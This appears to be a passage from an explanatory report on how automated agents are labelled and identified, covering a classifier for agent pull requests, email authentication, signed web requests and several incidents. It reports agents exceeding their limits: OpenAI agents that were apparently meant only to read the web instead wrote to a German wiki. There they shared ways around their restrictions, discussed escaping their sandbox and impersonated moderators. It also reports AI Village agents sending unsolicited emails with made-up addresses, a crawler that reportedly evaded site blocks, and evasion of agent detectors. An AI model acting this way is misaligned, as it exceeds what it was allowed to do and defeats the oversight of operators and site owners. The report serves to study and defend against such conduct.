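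Some people in the human group had used agents. Ghaleb searched the group's pull requests for explicit signs of this, such as a credit line naming an AI tool, and found them in 334, or 5%. AIDev had labelled these pull requests as human because they came from people's accounts. The 5% is a minimum because the search missed people who used an agent without saying so.

AgenTag's ratings suggest there were more. It rated 87 of the human pull requests as more than 90% likely to be an agent's, and 39% of those contained an explicit disclosure of AI use that was not in the system's input. That is nearly eight times the rate in the whole group, so high ratings were clearly related to AI use, but this doesn't show that the other 61% were also agents' work. Ghaleb read the 40 highest-rated cases himself. Fourteen disclosed the use of AI, most of the rest had a structure typical of agents, and he judged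 ten inconclusive.

A maintainer should be careful about acting on such ratings because, as with the classifier for unflagged bots on Wikidata, the people wrongly flagged can outnumber the agents caught if agents submit only a small share of a project's pull requests. Ghaleb likewise considers AgenTag's ability to spot agents it wasn't trained on good enough to choose pull requests for closer review, but not to decide who wrote them.

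The agents' behavior also changes over time. The pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, and when Ghaleb trained a text-only version of the classifier on the earliest 70% and tested it on the rest, its macro F1 fell from 0.805 to 0.749. The score for Claude Code fell to 0.43. Vendors have replaced their models several times since, so a classifier trained on this data would probably do worse on the agents of late 2026.

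Neither study tested deliberate disguise. Removing a credit line from the data shows what happens when an agent isn't labeled but still writes as usual, whereas an operator who wanted to hide could instruct the agent to write like a person. In January Ghaleb thought that evading detection would require sophisticated knowledge of the classifier and would probably be rare. By August he was warning that an instruction in a project file might be enough to lower accuracy, but he left testing this to future work. The existing data could not have settled the question, because AIDev included only agent pull requests identified by a bot account, a committer name, a platform record or a credit line. The classifiers were therefore not trained on examples from agents that had successfully hidden.

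## Email authentication

For most of email's history, a sender could put a false name on a message as easily as on a commit. *Forward Pass* (2023) recounts that the original design of SMTP, the protocol mail servers use to pass messages to one another, had no way to check who a sender was. Email also has no central platform that could assign labels. Google, a university and a town council can each run a mail server, and each decides what to do with messages from the others.

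Mail providers have settled on three checks: SPF, DKIM and DMARC. Together they can label a message with the domain (the part of an address after the "@") that takes responsibility for it.

### Three checks on one message

Suppose the town council emails Ana a notice. The council's server gives her email provider's server a return address for reports of failed delivery, called the envelope address, which Ana normally never sees. The message also has a "From" line with an address that she does see. SMTP doesn't require the two addresses to match, and honest senders often use different ones, for instance when an outside company sends their newsletters.

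SPF (Sender Policy Framework) checks the envelope address. The council uses the DNS, the internet's public directory of domain names, to publish a list of the servers that may send its mail. Ana's provider looks up the list for the domain in the envelope address and checks whether the connecting server is on it.

With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the council's server digitally signs all or part of the message with a secret key and puts the signature in a header field, a line of technical information sent with the message. The field also names the signing domain. Ana's provider fetches the matching public key from that domain's DNS records and uses it to check the signature.

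Neither SPF nor DKIM checks the address Ana sees, so a spammer who owns a domain can publish an SPF list for it, sign messages with its key, and pass both checks with the council's address in the "From" line. DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance) addresses this by requiring a message to pass SPF or DKIM for a domain that matches the one in the "From" line. The standard's term for this match is "alignment". Under relaxed alignment, the default, two domains match if they fall under the same organisation's domain, as mail.council.example and council.example do. Strict alignment requires them to be identical.

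None of this applies unless the council publishes a DMARC record, where it states how it would like receivers to treat messages that fail. It can express no preference ("none"), call them suspicious ("quarantine") or ask receivers to refuse them ("reject"). It can also request reports on mail that uses its domain, which often reveal legitimate servers that its staff forgot to set up.

*Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026) is the current specification. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, published it on 20 May 2026 with two documents on reporting (*IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification*, 2026). The new specification replaces a 2015 version that was only informational.

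### A notice that passes and a forgery that fails

The table follows the council's notice, a forgery of it, and a copy that reaches Ana through her old university, which forwards her mail.

| | Council's notice | Forged notice | Forwarded notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain Ana sees | council.example | council.example | council.example |
| Envelope domain | mail.council.example | bulk.example | mail.council.example |
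| SPF | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| DKIM | Valid for council.example | Valid for bulk.example | Valid for council.example |
| Matches the visible domain | SPF and DKIM | Neither | DKIM |
| DMARC | Pass | Fail | Pass |

The forger's message passes SPF and DKIM, but only for bulk.example, so it fails DMARC. The forwarded notice fails SPF because it arrives from the university's server, which isn't on the council's list. It still passes DMARC because its DKIM signature is valid and DMARC needs only one match.

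Mailing lists cause more trouble because they send each member's message on from their own server, often with a footer or a subject tag that invalidates the signature. An honest message can therefore fail both checks. For this reason, Herr and Levine prohibit receivers from rejecting a message solely because the domain's policy is "reject". Without other evidence, receivers should treat the policy as "quarantine". They concede that few receivers take such precautions and that their advice is unlikely to change this. Mailing lists have responded by rewriting the "From" line, often to the list's own address. The message then passes, but the label identifies the list instead of the person who wrote the message.

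### What a pass proves

A DMARC pass shows that the owner of council.example authorised the use of that domain in the message. Herr and Levine stress that a pass implies nothing about the message's merit or the domain owner's honesty, and that a receiver may still reject the message.

The checks also validate only the domain in the address, not the part before the "@", so only the council's own system can stop a clerk from writing as the mayor. They ignore the display name, the free text that many mail programs show more prominently than the address. A scammer can also register a domain that looks like the council's and pass every check. DMARC's designers considered S/MIME, a standard for signatures between individual users, but judged it a poor fit for a system about domains and too hard to deploy.

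None of the checks tests whether a person wrote the message or decided to send it. Of the four facts a label might establish, a pass comes closest to identifying the responsible operator, and only when the operator has its own domain. If the visible domain is gmail.com, the label identifies Google, and only Google can connect the message to an account.

To forge the council's label, someone needs the council's secret key, control of its DNS records, or access to a server on its SPF list. SPF lists are the weak point because a broad list may include servers that strangers can use. Herr and Levine report that many domain owners published very broad lists, since receivers seldom enforced them. The IETF working group discussed dropping SPF from DMARC but couldn't agree.

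### How much mail carries the label

Surveys show that many domains lack email authentication records. *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025) found SPF records on 56.5% of 12 million domains. Some owners use SPF to declare that they send no mail. Among domains that can't receive email, 10.4% had an SPF record, and more than half of those records authorised no senders. DMARC is rarer. DMARCguard's *State of Email Authentication 2026* (2026) found it on 30.4% of 5.5 million domains, and only 12.8% had a policy of "quarantine" or "reject".

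A survey of domains gives an abandoned website as much weight as a bank, so counting messages gives a better estimate of coverage, though published figures disagree. TechnologyChecker's *DMARC Adoption Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) cites data from Cloudflare, which also scans email, showing that 5.26% of messages came from domains without a DMARC policy, down from 6.54% a year earlier, and that 89% passed DMARC. DMARCPulse cites another Cloudflare analysis in which nearly 46% of 450 million emails failed, and argues that many of those were legitimate. The two sets of figures can't describe the same mix of mail. If many of the failures were legitimate, as DMARCPulse argues, a receiver that refused everything without a valid label would lose a lot of wanted mail.

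### The rules for bulk senders

Large mailbox providers have gradually stopped treating unlabelled mail as normal. In 2022, Google began requiring some form of authentication for messages to Gmail. It reported in *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* that its users then received 75% fewer unauthenticated messages.

In February 2024, Google introduced stricter rules for anyone who sends 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts. Under its *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, these senders must authenticate their mail, avoid sending unwanted messages and make it easy to unsubscribe. Google began with temporary delivery failures, so that senders could fix their systems before it rejected any messages, and delayed enforcing the DMARC requirement until at least June 2024. In November 2025, it stepped up enforcement, permanently rejecting some messages.

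Yahoo introduced similar rules in February 2024 but set no fixed threshold. Marcel Becker of Yahoo said any organisation that regularly sends mass messages should consider itself a bulk sender, according to Mailgun, an email delivery company. Microsoft followed on 5 May 2025 for its consumer services, including Outlook.com and Hotmail. It requires senders of more than 5,000 messages a day to pass both SPF and DKIM, with at least one matching the visible sender domain, TechnologyChecker reports. Microsoft rejects bulk mail that doesn't comply, according to DMARC Report.

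All three companies accept a DMARC policy of "none", so a bulk sender must label its own mail but needn't ask anyone to act against forgeries of it. In Mailgun's survey, 36.9% of senders didn't know about the rules, although many small senders didn't need to.

Google later gave Forbes figures on the effect, and Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* repeats them. Unauthenticated messages to Gmail users fell by 65%, and 265 billion fewer were sent in 2024. If both figures refer to the same period, roughly 140 billion unauthenticated messages remained. Valimail, which sells authentication services, also counted 2.5 million domains that added authentication records in the first sixty days of 2024.

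These are large changes in labelling, but they don't show how much spam fell. A spammer who sets up SPF and DKIM drops out of the unauthenticated total even if they send just as many messages. BetaNews' *Less than eight percent of top domains implement the toughest DMARC protection* comes closer to measuring harm. It reports that the share of phishing emails that receivers accepted in the United States dropped from 68.8% in 2023 to 14.2%, and links such falls to national DMARC mandates. However, the data come from a vendor, and the bulk-sender rules and better filters arrived in the same years, so they may explain part of the drop.

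### Spam with a valid label

Plenty of spam and phishing is properly authenticated. In 2023 Cloudflare reported that 89% of unwanted messages had passed SPF, DKIM or DMARC. If passing any one of them was enough, the forged council notice would have counted too, so the pass rate for DMARC alone is more informative. The security company Darktrace analysed 17.8 million phishing emails and found that 62% passed DMARC, according to Security Magazine's *62% of phishing emails can bypass DMARC verification checks* (2024).

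An older academic study, *Characterizing the Networks Sending Enterprise Phishing Emails* (2024), found a much lower pass rate than Darktrace did. Only 10.4% of the phishing emails it examined passed DMARC in January 2020, and the rates were similar a year later. The two figures don't establish a trend, because the samples differ. The study's data contained few phishing emails from large services such as Gmail and Outlook, whose mail is likely to pass, and a security company may mainly see emails that earlier filters let through. Fewer than half of the legitimate emails in the study passed. When the researchers trained a classifier to separate phishing from legitimate mail, the authentication results were the least useful input.

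Attackers can get a valid, accurate label without forging anything. Some register their own domains, and Cloudflare found newly registered domains in 30% of the threats it detected. In a separate article, Cloudflare describes how others open accounts with popular providers such as Google and Microsoft, whose servers then authenticate the mail.

The label affects delivery over time because mail providers use it to build a reputation for each domain. A provider records how users respond to a domain's messages and uses that record to decide whether later ones go to the inbox, go to the spam folder or are not delivered. Without authentication, a spammer could ruin the council's reputation by forging its address. Herr and Levine explain that a receiver can safely count messages that pass DMARC towards the domain's reputation, and should leave out those that fail. Google won't help a sender with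 delivery problems if users report more than 0.3% of its messages as spam.

A penalty on a domain works best against an operator that can't easily abandon it, such as the council, whose address every resident knows. A spammer can buy another domain, but receivers can compensate by being wary of domains with no history, and Google put domains that were new to bulk sending on a faster enforcement schedule. Shared domains are harder to penalize because a provider that blocked gmail.com would lose the mail of everyone who uses it. An agent with an ordinary Gmail account therefore benefits from a reputation that other people built, and Google has to find and close the account to stop it.

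Email senders still face a greater penalty for leaving the label off than bots on X or visitors to most websites do. A few companies run so many inboxes that their refusal to accept unlabelled bulk mail is effectively a general rule. People who want web requests to carry signatures would need websites to apply similar pressure.

### The header for automatic messages

A separate header field, Auto-Submitted, does indicate whether software sent a message. *Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail* (Moore, 2004) defines three main values. "Auto-generated" is for messages a program sends unprompted, such as a nightly report, "auto-replied" is for automatic answers, and "no" marks a message as sent by a human. Recipients may assume that a message with any value other than "no" was not sent by hand.

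Moore's main concern was mail loops. If two people on holiday both have automatic replies switched on, their programs may answer each other indefinitely. A program that follows the standard doesn't reply to a message marked as automatic. Moore also recommended that automated services use a "From" address that reaches the human who maintains them, so people could ask for corrections.

The Auto-Submitted label is self-declared, and no published count shows how many automatic messages have it, though software projects provide some evidence of use. Review Board, a program for reviewing code, added the label in 2011, following the bug tracker Bugzilla (Review Board's *Mark generated e-mails with 'auto-generated' according to RFC 3834*, 2011). The support-desk program django-helpdesk puts "auto-replied" on its automatic answers. But when someone proposed that the web framework Django mark all its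 emails as automatic by default, a developer objected that a general-purpose framework can't be sure no person is behind a message (Django's *Add RFC 3834 Auto-Submitted header to emails by default*). Developers of CiviCRM, which charities use to manage their contacts, closed a similar request as "Won't Fix" (CiviCRM's *Auto-Submitted header should be added*).

Labeling automatic replies benefits operators because it helps prevent mail loops, which flood their own servers too. This benefit is smaller when an agent writes to strangers, and the agent's operator probably wants the messages to look personal. The field exists partly so that recipients can filter out automatic mail. Mail programs don't usually display it, so it would do little to inform the person reading.

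### The email to Rob Pike

On 25 December 2025 an AI agent emailed Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go, to thank him for his contributions to computing. The agent belonged to AI Village, a project of the nonprofit Sage that gives AI models computers and broad goals and publishes what they do. The goal that day was to "do random acts of kindness". Pike responded on Bluesky, writing in part, "I can't remember the last time I was this angry."

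Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, reconstructed the incident from the project's logs. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, found Pike's address in the public record of a GitHub commit. It then wrote the email in Gmail's ordinary web page, clicking and typing through several sessions over about six minutes. The message was the 59th in the agent's sent folder. The agent had already thanked two other well-known programmers, Anders Hejlsberg and Guido van Rossum, that day.

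Pike's screenshot shows the sender as "Claude Opus 4.5 Model", with an agentvillage.org address. The message gave the project's web address and ended with a notice that he was interacting with an AI system. The screenshot doesn't include the technical headers, so the authentication results are unknown. But AI Village had given each agent an account on Google Workspace, Google's email service for organisations. Mail from a properly configured Workspace account would pass SPF and DKIM, and would also pass DMARC if the domain had a DMARC record.

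A pass would have shown Pike that the owner of agentvillage.org had authorised the use of its domain, so the message was very unlikely to be a hoax by someone pretending to be the project. It would not have identified Sage or any person there, or confirmed that Claude wrote the text. The model's name appeared in the display name, before the "@" and at the end of the message, and DMARC doesn't check whether any of these is true. Willison saw comments from people who were outraged at Anthropic, though it had no part in the experiment. His main objection was that no human had reviewed the email, which authentication also couldn't show. Gmail received the message as it would one typed by a person, so there was no obvious reason for it to add an Auto-Submitted field.

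The email was still unusually open about its origin. The notice was true, and the domain led to a public website with a full record of the agent's actions, which let Willison explain the incident within a day. Shambaugh, the matplotlib maintainer, had no similar way to find the operator of the agent that attacked him. But Pike objected to receiving the message at all, not to being deceived, so an accurate label couldn't resolve his complaint.

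The rules for bulk senders did not restrain AI Village's agents, which sent far fewer emails than Google's threshold of 5,000 a day. In a November blog post, AI Village reported that four of its agents had sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists in two weeks, or around 21 a day, and that most contained factual errors. The agents had made up most of the addresses.

Complaints had more effect. It's FOSS's *Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious Over This Appreciation Email* quotes the project's summary, which mentions objections from van Rossum and another programmer, Dan Abramov. After Willison's post, AI Village's co-creator Adam Binksmith said the team had instructed the agents not to send unsolicited email. Willison at first thought the team should have disabled the accounts instead, but then realised that an agent with a browser could open a free webmail account.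 Its messages would probably still have passed authentication, but the label would have shown the webmail company's domain instead of AI Village's, which was the only part that pointed to the project.

### A proposal to name the responsible human

*Agent Attribution Header Fields* (Chuang and Gustafsson, 2026), by two Google engineers, proposes an email header field called "Agent-of", which would mark a message as coming from an agent and give the email address of the human responsible for it. If one agent creates another, the new agent should inherit the address. The June 2026 document is an early draft, not an IETF standard, and expires on 21 December 2026.

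The sender would sign the field with DKIM. Before relying on it, the recipient's mail system would have to check that the domain of the responsible person's address matches the domain that signed the message, so an operator couldn't blame a stranger at another organisation. The check would also exclude some honest arrangements, such as an agent that sends from a company's domain for a freelancer with a Gmail address. A match wouldn't show that the named person had agreed to take responsibility or reads the mailbox. Chuang and Gustafsson call the field "simply a claim by the sender", and a sender can leave it out.

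## Signed web requests for bots and agents

Anyone can copy a user-agent string, so companies with well-known crawlers also publish the network addresses they use. A site can then check whether a visitor whose user-agent string names OpenAI's search crawler comes from one of OpenAI's addresses. OpenAI still gives sites both the user-agent strings and the addresses of its crawlers.

*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) explains why this works badly for agents. An agent that runs in Chromium may have to call itself Chrome so that pages display properly, even if its operator would like sites to know what it is. Many operators rent servers from cloud companies, so the same address can appear on both the operator's list and the cloud company's, with little evidence of who is using it. Buying a block of addresses is expensive, and the block may come with a bad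 reputation from its previous users. Some vendors don't identify their traffic at all. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026), a study of how search agents treat the web's existing rules, describes requests from xAI's search agent that look like a browser's and come from more than a thousand networks.

### How sites treat a name they can't check

In October 2026, Chen, Chen and Karray tested how an agent's declared name affects its access to websites (*Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, 2026). They fetched pages from 4,705 popular sites with a program identified as Chrome, then fetched the same pages from the same address under 15 other identities. Only the user-agent string differed, except for one identity that requested a different page format. When the program used the name ChatGPT-User, which OpenAI uses for fetching pages at a user's request, 21.2% of the sites refused it. The figure was 17.7%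 for Anthropic's equivalent, Claude-User, 5.7% for an invented research bot and 0.5% for Firefox.

The researchers then used Anthropic's real fetcher to request 180 of the pages that sites had refused to serve to their imitation. The real fetcher also uses the name Claude-User, but it connects from an address on Anthropic's published list. It received 77% of the pages, and the sites blocked it on only 2%. It declined to fetch another 14% because the sites had opted out. Most of the sites therefore allow Anthropic's fetcher and had refused the imitation because its claim to be Claude-User was unproven.

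Chen and his co-authors conclude that declaring an AI identity has little downside for vendors with their own address ranges and a large one for everyone else. Their figures support the claim about vendors better than the claim about everyone else. The program that 21.2% of sites refused was an impostor, whereas an honest small operator would use its own unfamiliar name, as the invented bot did. That bot did well overall, but 32% of sites behind Akamai, a large traffic-filtering company, refused it. An operator could avoid those refusals by identifying its agent as Chrome.

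### Cloudflare's accusation against Perplexity

In August 2025, Cloudflare accused the AI search company Perplexity of doing roughly that. Some of Cloudflare's customers complained that Perplexity could still read their pages after they had blocked both of its declared crawlers and disallowed them in robots.txt, a file that states which bots may visit a site.

Corral, Singhal and colleagues, in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*, describe how Cloudflare tested this complaint. Cloudflare bought new domains that no search engine had indexed, disallowed all bots in robots.txt, and set the firewall to block Perplexity's declared crawlers. When asked about the sites, Perplexity still gave details of their content. After the firewall blocked a declared crawler, requests arrived with a user-agent string for Chrome on a Mac, from several networks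 and from addresses outside Perplexity's published range.

Cloudflare used machine learning and network data to look for the same client elsewhere, and reported finding it on tens of thousands of domains. It counted 3–6 million requests a day from this client, compared with 20–25 million from Perplexity's declared crawler. ChatGPT stopped when it met the same restrictions. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and began blocking the undeclared client.

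Perplexity's *Agents or Bots?* (2025) says Cloudflare mistook other companies' traffic for Perplexity's. Perplexity attributes the 3–6 million requests to Browserbase, a service that runs browsers in the cloud for many customers, and says it sent fewer than 45,000 requests a day through that service. It also objects to the comparison with crawlers, which copy millions of pages in advance. Perplexity says its agent fetches a page because a user has just asked about it, and doesn't store the page or train on it.

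The test is strong evidence that Perplexity got around the blocks at least sometimes. Hardly anyone else knew that the domains existed, and Perplexity could describe pages that had blocked its declared crawlers. It would still have gotten around the blocks if it had used Browserbase's browsers to do it. Fast Company Middle East noted that Perplexity didn't deny bypassing robots.txt but called it justified.

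The scale is much less certain. Cloudflare didn't publish the fingerprint it used to recognise the client. If the fingerprint matched Browserbase's browsers in general, the count would include other customers' requests. By Perplexity's figures, its own share would be at most 1.5%. Outsiders can't check this, because a generic user-agent string and a rented address don't show whose request it was.

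### How a signed request works

Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard for replacing such guesswork with digital signatures. The main description of it is a draft by Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google. It does for web requests roughly what DKIM does for email. The operator publishes its public key in a key directory, a small file at a fixed location on its own domain. When the operator's agent requests a page, it signs chosen parts of the request and names the domain where the directory is. The site fetches the directory, finds the public key and checks the signature. It can keep a copy of the directory for later requests.

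Willison captured a signed request from ChatGPT's agent in August 2025. The table lists the parts that matter for identification.

| Part of the request | Content | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| User-agent string | Chrome | Names the browser; the signature doesn't cover it |
| Signature-Agent | chatgpt.com | Tells the site where to find the public key |
| Covered parts | The site's domain, the method, the path and the Signature-Agent field | Changing any of these makes the signature invalid |
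| created | 20:53:58 UTC, 4 August 2025 | Start of the signature's life |
| expires | 21:53:58 UTC, the same day | End of its life, an hour later |
| nonce | A long random string | Lets a site recognise a signature it has already seen |
| keyid | A string calculated from the public key | Selects the right key in the directory |
| tag | web-bot-auth | States what the signature is for |
| Signature | A long string | The value that the site checks |

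The method distinguishes, for example, reading a page from submitting a form, and the path identifies the page. The signature covers the domain, so a site that receives this request can't reuse it to pose as ChatGPT's agent on another site. Someone who copied the request could still send it to the same page again within the hour. The nonce prevents this only if the site checks it against the nonces it has already received. *web-bot-auth*, an explanation on a personal blog, reports that Cloudflare doesn't check nonces and instead recommends that signatures expire after about a minute.

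The September 2026 draft permits much looser signatures than this one. An agent must sign the site's domain or the full address of the page, along with its own Signature-Agent field, and must include the creation time, expiry time, key identifier and tag. The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours of creation. If a signature covers only the domain and the Signature-Agent field, anyone who obtains a copy can use it for any request to that site until it expires. The August version also recommended a nonce, but the September version leaves that to the general standard for signing web requests.

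Neither the looser signature nor the one from ChatGPT covers the body of the request, which would contain a comment's text. If Ana's agent signed its requests this way, someone who intercepted the request with her comment could replace "The Mill Road bridge reopens on Monday" with something else, and the signature would still be valid. To prevent this, the agent has to add a digest, a short value calculated from the body, and sign that too. Meunier and Major don't require a digest because most automated requests only read pages.

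Encryption normally stops strangers from intercepting requests, but companies that filter traffic for a site can see them. Patton (2025), an engineer at Cloudflare, told an IETF mailing list in October that he and a colleague feared the signing mechanism "may be insufficient for the security of the use case". They proposed tying each signature to the encrypted connection that carries it, so that a copied signature would not work on any other connection. The September draft does not require this.

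It also has no way to revoke a stolen key. The operator can remove the key from its directory, but sites will accept it until they refresh their copies of the directory. In the draft's example, a site may keep its copy for a day.

Meunier and Major assume that operators want the public to know which agent is making a request, and tell those who don't to use something else. But they advise against giving a person their own key, because sites could use it to track that person. They prefer keys that represent a company, a role or a piece of software, so a site won't normally learn from the key which user sent an agent.

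### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature shows that someone with a key published at chatgpt.com signed the covered parts of the request. If the site fetched the key directory itself over an encrypted connection, it also knows the directory came from that domain. Meunier and Major note that this doesn't establish who operates the agent, whether it is harmless, or whether anyone authorised the request. As with email, a spammer can sign every request correctly and switch to a new domain when sites block the old one. The draft doesn't try to prevent this, because it is meant for honest operators who want sites to recognise them from one visit to the next.

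The signature also does not show that an AI model was involved. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that an ordinary script can use an authenticated agent identity just as it can use a person's login. This may not matter to a site that wants to limit abuse, but it matters to a service that wants to admit only agents.

Signatures are least informative when the signing service has many customers. Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* lists the agent's access as "intermediary", meaning that end users can control the agent. Cloudflare's directory gives the same label to its own Browser Run, which customers use to take screenshots, extract content and operate AI agents (Cloudflare). A well-meaning user and an abusive one can therefore send requests under the same identity, and a site that blocks that identity blocks both, as a mail provider would by blocking gmail.com.

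Browserbase announced that Web Bot Auth would let it "assert the good intentions of our customer's agents in a cryptographically secure way". Cryptography can secure that assertion without making it true. Sites could trust it only as far as Browserbase knew what its customers' agents were doing and stopped the harmful ones. Signing does give Browserbase a reason to supervise the agents, since their misconduct would damage its reputation with sites.

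A signature from Browserbase alone would not have resolved the dispute over Perplexity's traffic, because it would have identified the browser service but not the company using it. The draft allows two signatures on one request. In its example, an agent signs the request and passes it to a remote browser, which signs both the request and the agent's signature. The site learns that the browser forwarded something the agent had signed, but not that the agent authorised the browser to act for it. If Perplexity and Browserbase had both signed this way, Cloudflare could have counted Perplexity's requests.

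*Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) suggests adding signed fields that state whom the agent represents and what it intends to do. Web Bot Auth can cover extra fields like these, but the operator's signature doesn't prove that a statement of intent is true.

Most web requests are unsigned, including nearly all those from people's browsers. Meunier and Major stress that a site can't tell from a missing signature whether the sender is a person, a bot or someone trying to hide. They also distinguish an invalid signature from one that a site can't check, for instance because the operator's directory is temporarily offline, and advise sites not to treat an uncheckable signature as a forgery.

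### Who signs and who verifies

OpenAI was the first large vendor to sign an agent's requests. DataDome, which sells bot detection, dates the start of signing to 25 July 2025. ChatGPT Agent was still the only agent in that year's survey by Staufer and colleagues that signed its requests. OpenAI has since extended signing to a newer product, ChatGPT Work's cloud browser. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, the browser signs its outbound requests so that sites can confirm they come from ChatGPT.

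Google followed in May 2026 by publishing instructions for verifying signatures, because some of its agents were starting to use them (Google's crawling changelog). Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* states that only some requests from Google-Agent, its name for agents that act on a user's instructions, are signed. Signed requests use the identity agent.bot.goog. A site therefore can't reject a request that claims to be from Google-Agent just because it is unsigned, and has to check it against Google's list of IP addresses instead.

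Smaller companies have also promised support. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* has endorsements from Browserbase, Anchor Browser and Block, which makes an open-source agent called Goose. These are statements by business partners at a launch, so they don't show how many requests the companies sign.

Several popular agents don't sign their requests. In May 2026, Wang and colleagues gave four examples: OpenAI's Atlas Agent, Browser Use, Skyvern and Comet, the browser over which Amazon has sued Perplexity. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent does sign, so a vendor's name on a list of signers doesn't mean that all its agents sign. One practical difference between the two OpenAI agents is that ChatGPT Agent runs on OpenAI's servers, where OpenAI controls the secret key. An agent on a customer's laptop would need either a key on that laptop, which the customer could copy, or a way to have the vendor's servers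 sign each request.

Verification is easier to find. Google reports that the major bot-detection services, content delivery networks (which deliver and often filter a site's traffic) and web firewalls support it. Sites can also build their own verifiers, as the ticket seller SeatGeek did for ChatGPT Agent's signatures. Its engineers made several small errors, such as leaving search terms in a path that should have excluded them, and found them by comparing their results with those of Cloudflare's published code. Their experience suggests that a company with a technical team can verify signatures without an intermediary, though the owner of a small website probably can't.

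Nobody appears to have published the share of automated requests that are signed. Cloudflare could estimate it for the sites it serves, but its published figures measure other things. Its *Content Independence Day, one year on* (2026) reports that more than half of internet traffic is now non-human and attributes this to agents, although the total would include every kind of bot. In June 2026, 52% of requests from the crawlers Cloudflare identified were for AI training. The signed share is probably small, because OpenAI's instructions for its crawlers still rely on user-agent strings and IP addresses, and only some of Google's agents sign their requests. *ChatGPT Agent*, published by HUMAN Security, which also verifies signatures, describes ChatGPT's agent as one of the few automated clients that identify themselves cryptographically.

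The standard is unfinished. The IETF's Web Bot Auth working group adopted the draft on 1 September 2026, according to the IETF's history of the document. In early September, the group had not yet sent it to the body that approves internet standards (Meunier and Major). The target date for that step was 30 April 2026, according to the same personal blog that described Cloudflare's nonce policy. The draft expires on 5 March 2027 unless the group replaces it. Such expiry dates are routine for drafts.

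### Who decides which agents may use the web

In its broadest complaint against Cloudflare, Perplexity warned of a "two-tiered internet" in which people's access depends on whether infrastructure companies have approved their tools. Cloudflare had just accused Perplexity of evading blocks, but others see the same possibility. South thinks Web Bot Auth could produce a two-tiered web where trusted, identified agents get access and anonymous ones face restrictions. He considers this promising but thinks it raises profound questions about the open web.

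A few companies already have much influence over access. Chen and colleagues found that Cloudflare and Akamai stood in front of 49% of the sites in their study and accounted for 75% of the refusals of AI identities. Sites whose robots.txt did not disallow on-demand fetchers accounted for 88% of the refusals of those fetchers, so an operator that read the published rules would have expected to get in. The study can't show whether the site's owner or the filtering company chose each rule, since an owner may have switched on a setting without knowing everything it blocks.

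Cloudflare has several roles in this market. According to its *Bot Traffic Worldwide*, it manually approves the services on its verified list. It investigated Perplexity, announced its findings and removed the company from the list, but did not describe a way to appeal. It also employs one of the draft's two authors and runs Browser Run, which competes with services such as Browserbase. None of this shows that Cloudflare has treated a competitor unfairly, but an operator that disagrees with Cloudflare's decision has few alternatives if two companies control access to half the sites it needs.

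Supporters can reply that Web Bot Auth makes identification less dependent on such companies. Anyone with a domain can publish a key without asking Cloudflare or paying for a block of addresses. The draft requires no prior relationship between an agent and a site, and any site can verify a signature, as SeatGeek does. A small operator could keep the same key for years and build a record of good behaviour, even if it changed servers. Now it has to rely on rented addresses that may carry someone else's reputation.

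This reply is right about identification, but Perplexity's objection is about admission. A new operator can prove on its first day that it controls its domain and still find that no site has a rule for admitting it. Most site owners will choose a setting such as "allow trusted agents" rather than examine individual keys, and whoever maintains the list behind that setting will decide which agents it admits.

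Competing lists could weaken that control. IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), a companion draft with authors from Cloudflare and Amazon, describes a standard file in which an operator can state its agent's identity, purpose and expected request rate. A browser maker, a publishers' association or a volunteer group could use such files to compile its own list, as independent groups already do with spam blocklists. These groups would find it harder to judge how the agents behave, because Web Bot Auth provides no way for sites to share their assessments of an agent. The companies that already filter the sites' traffic are therefore best placed to compare an agent's conduct across many of them.

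## OpenAI's agents on public wikis in 2026

ChatGPT's agent had been signing its web requests for ten months when other OpenAI agents began writing to a nearly abandoned German wiki. These other agents gave the site no label it could check, so outsiders had to work out whose they were from the traces they left.

The wiki, DseWiki, is a 25-year-old site for programmers that anyone can edit, though it had received only 20 edits in the previous decade. The fullest account of what happened there is collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, which Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd and two colleagues published on 4 September 2026. Von Arx runs Nightingale, an AI safety nonprofit. She and Byrd told Reuters they found the activity in late August while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agents.

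The researchers' best guess is that OpenAI had given the agents a timed task that involved looking up facts on the web. The agents were supposed to read web pages but not write to them. They started saving useful links on DseWiki on 24 May. From 16 June they also wrote to each other, pooling answers and sharing ways around their restrictions. By 19 June an administrator was deleting their pages, and one agent made a backup. An administrator who doesn't know the operator can delete pages or block addresses but can't ask anyone to stop the agents. The edits stopped abruptly on 22 June, apart from some on 1 and 2 July.

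Published counts of the edits differ mainly because they cover different things. Reuters reported more than 15,000 edits. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reports that researchers identified roughly 17,000 suspected agent edits on DseWiki and about 18,000 posts across all the sites they examined. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) places all 18,000 on DseWiki and reports that the agents used 3,700 different names. The number of agents could be higher or lower, since one agent could use several names and several agents could share one. The totals also omit a few deleted pages, because DseWiki keeps only edits longer than 64 characters.

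### The evidence that the agents were OpenAI's

According to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026), roughly half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher" and "OAIResearchMar26". The agents chose these names themselves, so the names are self-declared labels that a prankster could have typed. Some agents also impersonated the site's moderators. The researchers used the names as a lead but needed other evidence to confirm it.

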